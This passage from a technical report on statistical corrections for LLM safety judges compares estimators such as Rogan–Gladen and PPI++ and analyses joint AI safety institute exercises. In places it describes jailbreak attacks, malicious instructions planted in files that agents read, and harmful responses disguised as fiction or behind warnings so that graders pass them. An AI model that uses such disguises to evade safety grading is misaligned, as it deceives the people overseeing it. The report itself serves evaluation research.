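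The corrected rate also depends on how a laboratory picks the responses for human labelling. In the check of GPT-4o-mini described earlier, 99 of 100 flags were right and 13 of 100 passes were wrong, which implied an unsafe rate of 22% for a batch with 10% flagged. Sensitivity and specificity calculated directly from the same 200 labels are 88% and 99%, and with these values the Rogan–Gladen correction gives an unsafe rate of only about 10%.

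The gap arises because choosing responses by the judge's label distorts the sensitivity, though it doesn't change how often each label is correct. If the judge had flagged 10% of the original pool, then for every 1,000 responses it would have caught 99 unsafe ones and missed 117, a sensitivity of 46%. With that sensitivity, the Rogan–Gladen correction again gives 22%. A laboratory can avoid this distortion by estimating sensitivity from a random sample or one chosen by human label, or by reweighting its sample to match the pool.

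### How precise the corrected estimates are

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these methods and two others when the human-labelled responses are a random sample of the batch. Maximum likelihood chooses the unsafe rate, sensitivity and specificity that make all the observed labels most probable. The influence-function estimator uses the human labels to estimate the chance that a flagged response is unsafe and the chance that a passed response is unsafe, then averages those chances over the whole batch. In the example with 300 labels, the chances are 90.5% and 8.8%, and 900 of the 3,000 responses are flagged, so the estimate is 33.3%, the same as PPI++.

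Chen and colleagues prove that for two-valued labels, PPI++ with the best slope, maximum likelihood and the influence-function estimator are equally precise in large samples. Ordinary PPI is less precise, and Rogan–Gladen is less precise still unless the judge is perfect. If the judge gives grades instead of labels, the relation can be curved, and PPI++ is then no longer among the most precise methods.

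Here are the standard errors that the papers' formulas give for the judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, with 300 human labels and 2,700 other responses:

| Method | Standard error when 33.3% are unsafe (points) | Standard error when 2% are unsafe (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| PPI++ | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| PPI | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.5 | 1.8 |

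When the true unsafe rate is 2%, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is more than twice as uncertain as an estimate from the human labels alone. The judge flags 6.5% of responses, most of them wrongly, so a small error in its estimated specificity outweighs the true rate. A company that has to show its system is below a 5% ceiling would do better to use only the human labels than to correct this judge with Rogan–Gladen. PPI++ is no worse than the human labels alone, but only slightly better.

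Chen and colleagues simulated batches of 2,000 responses with true rates from 10% to 90%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity were each 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, and humans labelled 1%, 5% or 10% of the responses. They ran each combination 1,000 times. Every method except the uncorrected judge produced 90% intervals that contained the true rate about 90% of the time, though Rogan–Gladen's contained it too often when there were few labels. PPI++ and the influence-function estimator had the narrowest intervals, typically 35–55% narrower than PPI's. Maximum likelihood's were slightly wider than those two methods' intervals. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

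The next test estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two AI responses. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, and J ranged from only 0.14 to 0.46. Over 1,000 random splits with 10% of the votes as calibration data, the intervals from PPI++, maximum likelihood and the influence-function estimator contained the true win rate close to 90% of the time. Their average widths were 27 to 30 percentage points, compared with 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. In three of the six pairings of judge and comparison model, the uncorrected judge's intervals never contained the true rate.

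Even the best of these intervals are unimpressive. A random sample of 41 to 49 human votes, without a judge, gives an ordinary 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide when the win rate is near 50%. The theory implies that labels from a judge with a J between 0.14 and 0.46 can shorten such an interval by only about 1% to 10%. The experiment is good evidence that PPI++ is safer than Rogan–Gladen with a weak judge, but it is not good evidence that a weak judge is worth using.

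### Intervals and the choice of calibration labels

Lee and colleagues nevertheless favour the Rogan–Gladen correction because it stays unbiased when the share of correct answers differs between the calibration and test data. When they simulated this case, all the other methods they compared, including ordinary PPI, became biased. However, the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same in both datasets, which Rogan–Gladen requires.

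Their interval starts from the variance of the corrected rate:

Var = [x(1 − x)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of responses that only the judge grades, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe responses in the calibration data. The first term comes from chance variation in which responses are in the batch, and the other two come from uncertainty about the error rates. Dividing by J² makes the variance larger when the judge is weak. If J is 0.2, the standard error is five times what the numerator alone would give. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary successes and failures to the counts, which improves coverage in small samples.

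They tested the interval with a simulated judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of wrong ones. For each of 21 true accuracies, they ran 10,000 simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at all 21 accuracies. Intervals around the judge's raw score almost never contained it, except at a few accuracies where the judge's two kinds of mistake roughly cancelled.

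One test used Chatbot Arena data for six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the comparisons as calibration data. Coverage was between 95% and 99% over 100 random splits, and the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

Correcting the scores can make the ranking of models worse. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw scores put all six models in the right order in 86% of splits, but the corrected scores did so in only 46%. The judge's ranking was already good, and the correction added noise from the small calibration set. When 40% of the data went to calibration, the corrected scores gave the right order in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for the raw scores. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never gave the right order, while the corrected scores did in 37% of splits. A laboratory that only wants a ranking should check whether the correction is precise enough to help.

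Lee and colleagues also asked when a corrected judge beats a direct estimate from the same number of human labels, assuming the judge can grade unlimited responses for free. By their formula, the judge does better for true rates between about 17% and 83% if its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and between about 6% and 94% if both are 95%. If both are below about 85%, the judge never does better. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier benchmark for the judges.

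A laboratory can shorten Rogan–Gladen intervals somewhat by choosing how many safe and unsafe responses to calibrate on. Lee and colleagues first label a small pilot sample, such as ten of each, and then use the approximate ratio

m₀ / m₁ = (1/x − 1) × √[(1 − Sp) / (1 − Se)]

For the judge that flags 30% of responses, this gives 162 safe and 138 unsafe responses out of 300, compared with about 200 and 100 in a random sample. The standard error falls from 2.53 to 2.45 points, which is too small a gain to justify much effort. The rule also depends on the judge making few mistakes. At a true unsafe rate of 2%, the rule gives 37 unsafe responses, while the best number under the variance formula is about 11, because the rule uses the flagged rate of 6.5% instead of the true rate.

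PPI++ is the better choice for a laboratory that can label a random sample of every batch it wants to grade. But D6708 is meant to produce a correction that laboratories can apply to future sets without new human labels. Such a correction requires the slope of 1/J, which gives wide intervals and assumes that the error rates stay fixed.

### Precision of yes-or-no methods across laboratories

Food microbiologists have a similar problem when several laboratories test samples for a bacterium and each result is either positive or negative. The Bureau of Indian Standards' 2024 draft edition of ISO's technical report *Statistical analysis for evaluating the precision of binary measurement methods* (2021) explains that ISO 5725 assumes normally distributed errors and so isn't mathematically suited to binary data. The report covers five statistical methods. Some apply when each laboratory repeatedly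 tests nominally identical samples, and the others extend this to samples at several levels.

Takeshita and Suzuki (2020), in *Precision for binary measurement methods and results under beta-binomial distributions*, use a model in which every laboratory has its own probability pᵢ of a positive result. These probabilities come from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and the number of positives at each laboratory then follows the binomial distribution, as with tosses of a biased coin. The variance of a single yes-or-no result splits as follows:

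σ²(repeatability) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

σ²(between laboratories) = variance of pᵢ

σ²(reproducibility) = p(1 − p)

where p is the average of the pᵢ. The first two add up to the third.

In the *Listeria* example, ten laboratories each tested for the bacterium five times. Eight detected it every time, and two detected it three times out of five. The estimated variances are 0.060 within laboratories (repeatability) and 0.016 between them, for a total of 0.076. The between-laboratory variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points in the detection rate.

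The reproducibility variance is almost useless on its own because it depends only on the average rate of positives. It is 0.25 if every laboratory flags a response half the time at random, and also if half the laboratories always flag it and the other half never do. Only the split into within-laboratory and between-laboratory variance distinguishes inconsistent laboratories from laboratories that consistently disagree.

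Takeshita and Suzuki also propose a test for whether laboratories differ, but it needs correcting. Under their variance formulas, the two parameters of the beta distribution add up to the repeatability variance divided by the between-laboratory variance. The formula they use to fit the distribution inverts this ratio. The error affects the intervals used in the test but not the three variance estimates.

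To use the model for AI grading, laboratories would have to grade the same response repeatedly. Grading 200 different responses once each would count differences between the responses as grading variation. For example, if 30% of a set is unsafe and every laboratory labels every response correctly, treating the responses as repeats would give a repeatability variance of 0.21 when it should be zero. A laboratory that only wants the precision of the whole set's percentage can instead grade the entire set repeatedly, as D6300 requires, and analyse the percentages.

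### What the AI estimators leave out

The intervals of Lee and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues cover the chance error in which responses were in the batch and which ones the humans labelled. They treat the judge's set-up and the human panel as fixed. As the number of responses and labels grows, the width of the intervals shrinks towards zero, but only around the answer that this judge and panel would give.

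Suppose several laboratories run the same judge model with slightly different software, and all apply the same published Rogan–Gladen correction. Across laboratories, the judge's sensitivity has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and its specificity varies independently with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 2 points. At a true unsafe rate of 33.3%, the corrected results would vary between laboratories with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is as large as the standard error from 300 human labels. Using a hundred times as many responses and labels would reduce the standard error to 0.25 points but would not reduce the variation between laboratories. Two laboratories' corrected results would still have to differ by 7 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

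Each laboratory could calibrate its own judge against its own human panel. That would remove the differences caused by the judges' set-ups, but the corrected results would still reflect differences between the panels. If one panel calls 36% of a set unsafe and another calls 31% unsafe, the results would differ by the same five points even with perfect calibration. R_XY includes both kinds of variation because it comes from the reproducibility of each method.

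A joint study could supply the missing term for the judge. At least six laboratories would each run the judge several times on the same responses and calculate its sensitivity and specificity against one agreed set of human labels. The repeated runs would show how much each figure varies within a laboratory, and any further spread would be variation between laboratories. Measuring the same variation among human raters would require several panels.

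## What have joint tests by AI safety institutes found?

Government institutes have compared LLM judges with human annotators in two joint exercises. The institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. A multilingual exercise in February 2025 tested chatbots, and another in July 2025 tested agents. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines each institute's role in these exercises and an earlier pilot, found no later published exercise. The Network has since issued guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

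The institutes wanted to know how far they could rely on a judge, and mainly reported how often its labels differed from the human ones. A laboratory can't work out from that rate whether to make a correction, or what correction to make. Some of the language appendices are more useful because they contain judge and human results for the same outputs.

### The multilingual exercise

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the institutes' tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B). The full set had 699 prompts in five harm categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). The ten languages were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some languages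 had only part of the set. Cantonese, for example, had 148 prompts, none of them on jailbreaking.

A third model acted as the judge. The judge and human annotators each labelled the responses acceptable or unacceptable and decided whether each one was a refusal. The results come from a single run per language, but the judge and the humans labelled the same responses.

The judge and the humans disagreed in more than 5% of cases in six languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In these cases, the response usually began with a warning and then gave harmful content, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named person could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test requires and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge rated this acceptable,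 but the annotators thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead. In a French example, the model refused to reveal a password but said it was not "Delta012", which was the password. The judge classified this as keeping the password secret.

Some of this disagreement may be about what counts as harmful. The exercise lists a cursory warning followed by harmful content as an example of an unacceptable response. But the Cantonese annotator read the guidelines as allowing a response that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure, because the response included a disclaimer. The annotator found that rule questionable. Before anyone estimates a bias, the institutes should decide whether a warning makes harmful content acceptable.

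The percentages also seem to mix labels for acceptability with labels for refusal. In French, the judge and the humans agreed on acceptability in 97% of tasks but disagreed about refusals in 8% of the tasks from two of the three datasets. The headline figure of 8.3% therefore probably doesn't measure how often the judge misjudged harm.

### What the Japanese counts show

Japan's institute published full counts for 400 of the prompts, which came from an MLCommons benchmark. Vij and colleagues don't say which of the two models is which.

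| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to the humans | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Unacceptable responses the judge missed | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable responses the judge flagged | 0 | 0 |

The judge never flagged a response that the humans accepted. If that were always true, the right correction would be to multiply the judge's unacceptable rate by the inverse of its sensitivity. Its sensitivity was 51% for Model 1 and 37% for Model 2, but with so few unacceptable responses, that difference could easily be due to chance. Pooling the two models gives a factor of 2.13, which predicts unacceptable rates of 21.9% and 5.9%, with errors of about 1.6 points. Adding the best constant instead, 7.4 points, leaves errors of about 2.6 points.

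So far it looks as if a factor could correct this judge, although two response sets are far too few to establish that. The human labels are also a problem, because the institute's annotators could see the judge's label and the model's name. They may have hesitated to overrule a flag, which would help explain why there were no false alarms. Korea's annotators reported that the judge's output sometimes led a reviewer to reconsider. Japan's institute itself recommends hiding this information in future.

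### A discrepancy rate is not a bias

The institutes' discrepancy rate is the share of responses on which the judge and the humans gave different labels. Measured as shares of all responses,

discrepancy rate = misses + false alarms

bias in the unsafe rate = false alarms − misses

The Japanese data had no false alarms, so the discrepancy rate equals the size of the bias, which is 10 points for Model 1 and 4.75 for Model 2. In the check of GPT-4o-mini described earlier, 13 misses and one false alarm in 200 responses gave a discrepancy rate of 7% and a bias of −6 points.

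The 15.0% discrepancy rate for Telugu is compatible with many biases. The judge's unsafe rate would be 15 points too low if every disagreement were a miss, 15 points too high if every one were a false alarm, and unbiased if there were equal numbers of each. A discrepancy rate limits the size of the bias, so a rate of 2% would be reassuring, but it doesn't give the direction, so laboratories have to report misses and false alarms separately.

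### The agentic exercise

The July exercise covered English and eight other languages, adding Hindi and dropping Cantonese and Malay. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each language, involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Agent A used a larger closed-weights model, and Agent B used a smaller open-weights one. The agents' tools only simulated real actions.

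The tasks fell into three types. In 93 tasks, the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In 38, the request was harmless, but a file or web page that the agent read contained a malicious instruction. The agent passed if that instruction had no effect. The remaining 25 were harmless requests that were easy to carry out unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. The agent failed if it refused these requests.

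Two judge models graded the agents' actions, reasoning and final answers. The larger model disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports averages of about 23% and 28%.

In one typical disagreement, the user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges treated the request as harmless. In other cases, an agent started a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. Humans failed the agent for partial compliance, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished the task.

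France's institute addressed one of these causes: the original prompt required the judge to identify the type of task it was grading, even though the organisers already knew. The institute wrote a prompt without this step and tried it in a complete run of the benchmark. A change like this should come before any statistical correction, since it could prevent some of the errors that the correction would otherwise have to undo.

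Some discrepancy rates, which measure how often the judge disagrees with the annotators, are higher in the appendices than in the main text. The main text gives 41% as the smaller judge's highest rate in any language, but the appendices give 44% on fraud and 52% on leaks in Hindi, and 45% and 65% in Mandarin. The difference probably comes from tasks that the annotators marked "not applicable", for instance because a tool had failed. The main text's rates exclude these tasks, while the Mandarin appendix attributes part of its higher rate on leaks to them. For example, if annotators label 85 of 100 tasks and the judge disagrees on 30 of those, the discrepancy rate is 35%, but it rises to 45% if the other 15 tasks count as disagreements.

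Disagreement was much more common than in the multilingual exercise. Seah and colleagues think judging agents is harder, but warn that the models, risks and languages also differed. After feedback from the previous round, the institutes had also moved the judges' labels out of the main annotation sheet, though annotators could still consult them. If seeing the labels had made annotators more likely to agree with the judge in the multilingual exercise, moving the labels would explain part of the increase in disagreement.

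### Errors that cancel

Japan's appendix gives the pass rates of one judge and human annotators for each type of task, in English and Japanese. The table shows the judge's pass rate minus the annotators', in percentage points, so a positive number means the judge was more lenient. The last two rows combine the task types.

| Tasks | Agent | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | A | +16 | +14 |
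| Harmful request | B | +19 | +6 |
| Malicious instruction in a file or page | A | −39 | −29 |
| Malicious instruction in a file or page | B | +5 | −3 |
| Harmless request | A | 0 | +11 |
| Harmless request | B | +44 | +13 |
| All tasks | A | 0 | +2 |
| All tasks | B | +20 | +5 |

For Agent A in English, the judge and the humans each passed 88 of the 156 tasks. The judge passed 15 more of the harmful requests than the humans did and 15 fewer of the tasks with a malicious instruction. Their labels therefore differed on at least 30 tasks, a discrepancy rate of at least 19%, even though the judge's overall bias was zero. A laboratory that looked only at the totals would conclude that the judge needed no correction for this agent.

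The net error of zero also depends on the mix of tasks. If the test had contained only harmful requests and tasks with malicious instructions, in equal numbers, the judge would have been about 12 points too strict. A correction fitted to one mix would fail on another even if the judge, the agent and the language stayed the same. Seah and colleagues recommend reporting a separate pass rate for each type of task because the overall rate is hard to interpret. The cancelling errors are another reason to do so.

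The two agents also need different corrections. By the human labels, Agent A passed 56% of the English tasks and Agent B passed 26%, a gap of 30 points. By the judge's labels, the rates were 56% and 46%, a gap of 10 points. Adding a constant to both of the judge's rates would leave that gap unchanged. A linear correction could match both agents' English pass rates, since any two points lie on a line, but it would have to triple the judge's gap. In Japanese, the judge's gap was already close to the human one, at 24 points compared with 27.

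Kenya's results point to a possible cause. On fraud tasks in Kiswahili, the larger judge disagreed with the annotators on 19.5% of Agent A's tasks and 40.3% of Agent B's. The smaller judge disagreed on 22.1% and 53.2%. Agent B often asked for more input instead of refusing, or left the task incomplete, which made its behaviour harder to classify. The judges' error rates therefore depended on the system they were grading, which violates an assumption of the Rogan–Gladen correction.

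### The reversal in Mandarin

Both judges were more lenient than the annotators in most languages but stricter in Mandarin. Suppose a judge's pass rates are 10 points too high in the other languages and 10 points too low in Mandarin. Subtracting 10 points everywhere would correct the pass rates in the other languages but double the error in Mandarin. Averaging over all the languages would give a smaller correction that was wrong in every language.

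A single correction line can sometimes fit a bias that changes direction between languages, because a judge's bias can change sign as the unsafe rate rises, even with fixed error rates. That would require agents to have done much better or worse in one language, and they don't seem to have done so here. The human pass rates for Agent B were about 27% in Mandarin and 25% in Japanese, while the judge passed about 30% in Japanese. If the Mandarin reversal holds for Agent B as well as overall, the judge passed fewer than 27% in Mandarin. A single line would then have to convert the higher judge result, from Japanese, into the lower human one, so an agent that did better according to the judge would look worse after correction.

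D6708's test for set-specific bias would probably detect such a reversal if there were enough laboratories and response sets. The institutes would then have to use a separate correction for Mandarin or no correction.

The Farsi results suggest that the direction can also differ within a language. The smaller judge's disagreements with the annotators were 65% lenient and 8% strict on fraud tasks, but 43% lenient and 56% strict on leaks of sensitive information. The larger judge's disagreements on leaks were 68% lenient and 32% strict. The appendix gives a discrepancy rate of 31.8% for leaks. If that rate applied to each judge, the larger one's pass rate would be about 11 points too high and the smaller one's about 4 points too low.

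In the multilingual exercise, the judge's error in labelling refusals also changed direction between languages. On the 800 Japanese responses with published counts, the judge missed 159 refusals and labelled nothing a refusal that the human annotators hadn't. In Kiswahili, it labelled significantly more responses as refusals than the annotators did.

### Were these interlaboratory studies?

Both exercises involved enough institutes for an interlaboratory study, but the institutes mostly did different tasks. Singapore ran the main tests in every language and sent the outputs to the other institutes, each of which annotated one to three languages. In the agentic exercise, France, Japan, Kenya and Korea annotated French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Korean respectively, Australia annotated Mandarin, and Canada annotated Farsi and Telugu.

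This makes it impossible to separate the effect of the language from that of the laboratory. The judges may be unusually strict in Mandarin, or Australia's annotators may have been more lenient than the other institutes'. Either would produce the same reversal. The Mandarin annotators gave Agent A a lower pass rate than it received in English on every type of task, which doesn't suggest leniency, but the agent acted differently in the two languages.

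Some evidence suggests that language affects the judges themselves. In one fraud task from Kenya, a user asked the agent to pose as a sales agent and give a customer payment instructions. The annotators found that both agents complied fully in English and in Telugu, but the smaller judge failed the behaviour in English and passed it in Telugu. Canada's annotators looked for cases where humans had rated an agent the same in English and Farsi but a judge had not. They found this in 5% of cases for the larger judge and 15% for the smaller one.

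Canada's institute was responsible for three languages in the multilingual exercise, and the discrepancy rate was 15.0% for Telugu, 8.9% for Farsi and no more than 5% for Cantonese. Differences between institutes can't explain that spread. But the prompts differed, and the Telugu and Farsi results each came from a single annotator, so a strict or lenient annotator could account for much of it.

Each non-English set had human labels from only one institute and one run of each judge. D6708 calls for six laboratories per method, so the data can't provide a reproducibility limit or R_XY. Korea's institute reported significant disagreements among its four reviewers in the multilingual exercise, and some reviewers changed their own labels on a second look, but a single set of final labels doesn't show that variation.

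The exercises did include some repetition. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore's team ran the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice. It judged the results "sufficiently consistent" but gave no measure of the spread. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests independently, in slightly different computing environments. The main findings don't include a comparison of those results with Singapore's. Such a comparison wouldn't isolate grading error anyway, because each run produced new responses.

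The English annotations come closer to a test of human reproducibility. Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's labels for the agentic exercise, and the appendices contain slightly different English results:

| Source of the English human pass rate | Agent A (%) | Agent B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese appendix | 56.4 | 26.3 |
| Mandarin appendix (Australia) | 57.1 | 24.4 |
| Farsi appendix (Canada) | 57.1 | 24.4 |
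| Korean appendix | 59.5 | 24.0 |

The figures for the Japanese and Mandarin appendices combine their rates for each type of task. All four are close, but they agree less on individual types of task. For Agent B's 25 harmless requests, the pass rate is 28% (seven tasks) in the Japanese appendix and 12% (three tasks) in the Mandarin one. Different treatment of "not applicable" labels may explain part of this gap. The overall differences are much smaller than the 20-point difference between the judge and the humans for Agent B. However, the institutes were reviewing Singapore's annotations, and people who review existing labels will probably agree more than people who label from scratch.

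In a separate part of the agentic exercise, on cybersecurity, several institutes ran tests themselves. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested the same two models on the same two benchmarks, and analysed the results with a hierarchical model like the one described earlier. Their preferred version has terms for the AI model, benchmark, temperature, prompt and tools, but not for the institute. Each institute varied different settings, so any effect of the institute would have been hard to separate from the effects of those settings. These tests measured success at hacking challenges and didn't compare a judge with human safety labels.

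The stored agent outputs could still be used for a better study, in which six institutes independently label the 312 English outputs without seeing the judges' labels or Singapore's. Dividing the outputs by agent and type of task gives only six response sets, fewer than the ten that D6708 requires, but the study would provide a first estimate of how much human annotation varies between institutes. To check the Mandarin reversal, a second institute with Mandarin readers would have to label the same outputs that Australia labelled. If its annotators also passed more of them than the judges did, the reversal would more likely be due to the judges.

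## What happens when the calibration data do not cover the cases being graded?

A D6708 correction comes from a particular collection of response sets, so ASTM warns against applying R_XY to unfamiliar materials. According to the *Standard Practice for Statistical Assessment and Improvement of Expected Agreement*, the procedure's ability to detect sample-specific biases depends on which materials the laboratories chose. If none of the ten response sets contains fiction, every test can pass even though the laboratories don't know how the judge grades fiction.

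AI laboratories will be tempted to ignore this warning, since a reusable correction is meant for grading models that didn't exist at the time of the study. A new model may get a score outside the range of the calibration sets. It may also get a score within that range but write in a way that the judge grades inaccurately. Or the judge may have changed since the study, for instance because its provider replaced the underlying model.

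### Extreme scores and new judges

In the ten-set example, the judge's results ran from 5% to 50%. R_XY does not include the standard error of the fitted line. Even if the true relation is a straight line, that error is about 1 point in the middle of the range, 1.8 points where the judge's result is 50%, and 3.8 points where it is 80%.

When labels are pass or fail and error rates are fixed, an extreme score is only a minor problem for the Rogan–Gladen correction and is easy to notice.

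A new judge is also fairly easy to deal with. Fiedler notes that a laboratory can run it on the responses that humans have already labelled, which requires no new human work. This gives the judge's error rates on those responses but doesn't show how it will grade a new model, which is the harder problem.

### When old error rates still apply

Lee and colleagues propose reusing a judge's error rates on a new batch. To do this, a laboratory has to assume that the judge's label depends only on whether a response is truly unsafe. The error rates then still apply however much the share of unsafe responses changes.

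Ordinary PPI can be biased when the unsafe share differs between the calibration data and the new batch, even if the judge behaves identically in both. For example, if J is 0.6 and the unsafe share is 75% in the calibration data but 50% in the new batch, PPI's estimate is 10 percentage points too high.

Using the same judge and prompt every time does not guarantee that the condition holds. The judge's error rates may differ between kinds of unsafe response, and then a change in the mix is enough to break it. Suppose a judge flags 90% of unsafe responses written as plain instructions but only 30% of those written as fiction, and wrongly flags 5% of safe responses of either kind. In the calibration data, fiction makes up 10% of the unsafe responses, so the judge's overall sensitivity is 84%. A new model gives unsafe responses 30% of the time and writes 60% of them as fiction, so the sensitivity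 falls to 54%. The judge flags 19.7% of the new model's responses, a score that would not look suspicious. With the old error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction turns that into 18.6%, when the true rate is 30%.

Something similar happened in the multilingual joint test, where the judge accepted harmful responses because they began with a warning. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) measured how much wrapping harmful content in this way affects different graders. She combined 100 harmful requests with nine attack techniques and gave the resulting 900 prompts to two models. Eight graders then labelled every response as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish.

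The reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 128 of Gemma 3 12B's 900 responses as compliance. Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of the 900 as compliance. It called 96 of those 128 evasive and the other 32 refusals. The two graders still agreed on 78.0% of all responses, because most were plain refusals. If only compliance counts as unsafe, Llama's J is zero here, so the Rogan–Gladen correction would divide by zero.

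Another small grader, Qwen3-8B, did better, but its sensitivity depended on the attack. One attack shows the model examples of harmful answers before making the request. The other model, Qwen2.5 7B, complied with this attack in 10 responses according to the reference's labels, and the grader recognised 8 of them. It recognised only 45 of the 142 responses that complied with the other attacks. A laboratory that calibrated on the first attack would assume a sensitivity of 80% for the other attacks, when it was 32%.

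Bin Safi thinks the small graders respond to surface features. The rubric describes evasion partly in terms of fiction, educational overviews and disclaimers, and several of the attacks produce harmful answers in those styles. She didn't test this explanation by changing the prompt. The reference grader probably missed some compliance too. Human annotators labelled 188 of the responses. After weighting to match the full sets, their labels gave compliance rates of 27.1% and 28.2%, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% for the reference grader on the same items. The annotators used extra categories, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

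### How a low J enlarges the error

Fiedler derives the error that results from correcting model A's score with error rates measured on model B. In terms of unsafe rates, it is

error = [θ_A × (Se_A − Se_B) − (1 − θ_A) × (Sp_A − Sp_B)] / J_B

where Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each model. Take a judge with a J of 0.75 on model B, and suppose its sensitivity is 10 points lower on model A. If a third of A's responses are unsafe, the corrected rate is 4.4 points too low. With a J of 0.25, the same mismatch makes it 13.3 points too low.

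Under the formula, when 2% of responses are unsafe, a one-point change in specificity affects the corrected rate 49 times as much as a one-point change in sensitivity. If the judge wrongly flags 8% of A's safe responses instead of 5%, and J on model B is 0.75, the corrected rate is 5.9% instead of 2%, and the system fails a 5% ceiling. Large losses of sensitivity also matter. If 6% of responses are unsafe and sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 40%, the corrected rate is 2.8%, so a system that should fail the ceiling passes.

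Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. On each model, the judge's sensitivity equaled its specificity. One series varied J on the first model and kept it 0.05 higher on the second. Correcting both models with the same error rates gave a large bias at low J. Even at moderate J, the 95% intervals contained the true difference too rarely, although the gap in J was small.

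The other series fixed J at 0.3 on the first model and raised it on the second. When J was 0.3 on both, the uncorrected scores were already misleading, since a J of 0.3 shrinks a 5-point difference to 1.5 points. The bias of the shared correction grew with the gap in J. By the time the gap reached 0.3, the shared correction had a larger bias and worse coverage than the uncorrected scores. Collecting more responses doesn't solve this, because it narrows the interval around the wrong value.

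PPI++ with labels from both models kept its coverage close to 95% throughout both series. Rogan–Gladen with separate error rates for each model removed much of the bias but was still much less precise than PPI++.

### A corrected comparison with the wrong sign

Fiedler also tested the methods on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw the reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions served as calibration data, with true labels from the answer key. Because these tasks test accuracy rather than safety, the study can show how the corrections fail but not how often safety judges have this problem.

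In biology, Mistral Large's J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct solutions but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen (76.6% compared with 71.8%), but Mistral Large's raw scores ranked it lower (69.9% compared with 82.6%).

Here are the estimates of Gemma 3's lead in biology, in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The true lead is 4.8 points.

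| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as the shared correction | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |
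| PPI++, twice as many labels | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | 13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |

The shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points when it was actually ahead, and the true difference was well outside the correction's interval. When two models share error rates, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. Dividing −12.7 by Qwen's J of 0.38 gives about −33. As long as J is positive, a shared correction cannot reverse the sign of a raw comparison, so if the judge favours the wrong model, the correction makes the error larger.

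PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead, and three of its four intervals missed the true value. Fiedler links this to the judges' poor quality. An unlucky split could also plausibly explain it, since the study divided the questions at random only once. With a J of 0.09, the best slope for PPI++ on Gemma 3 is at most about 0.08, so the estimate for that model comes almost entirely from the 239 calibration questions. If Gemma 3 happened to do unusually well on those, the estimate would be too high with either judge.

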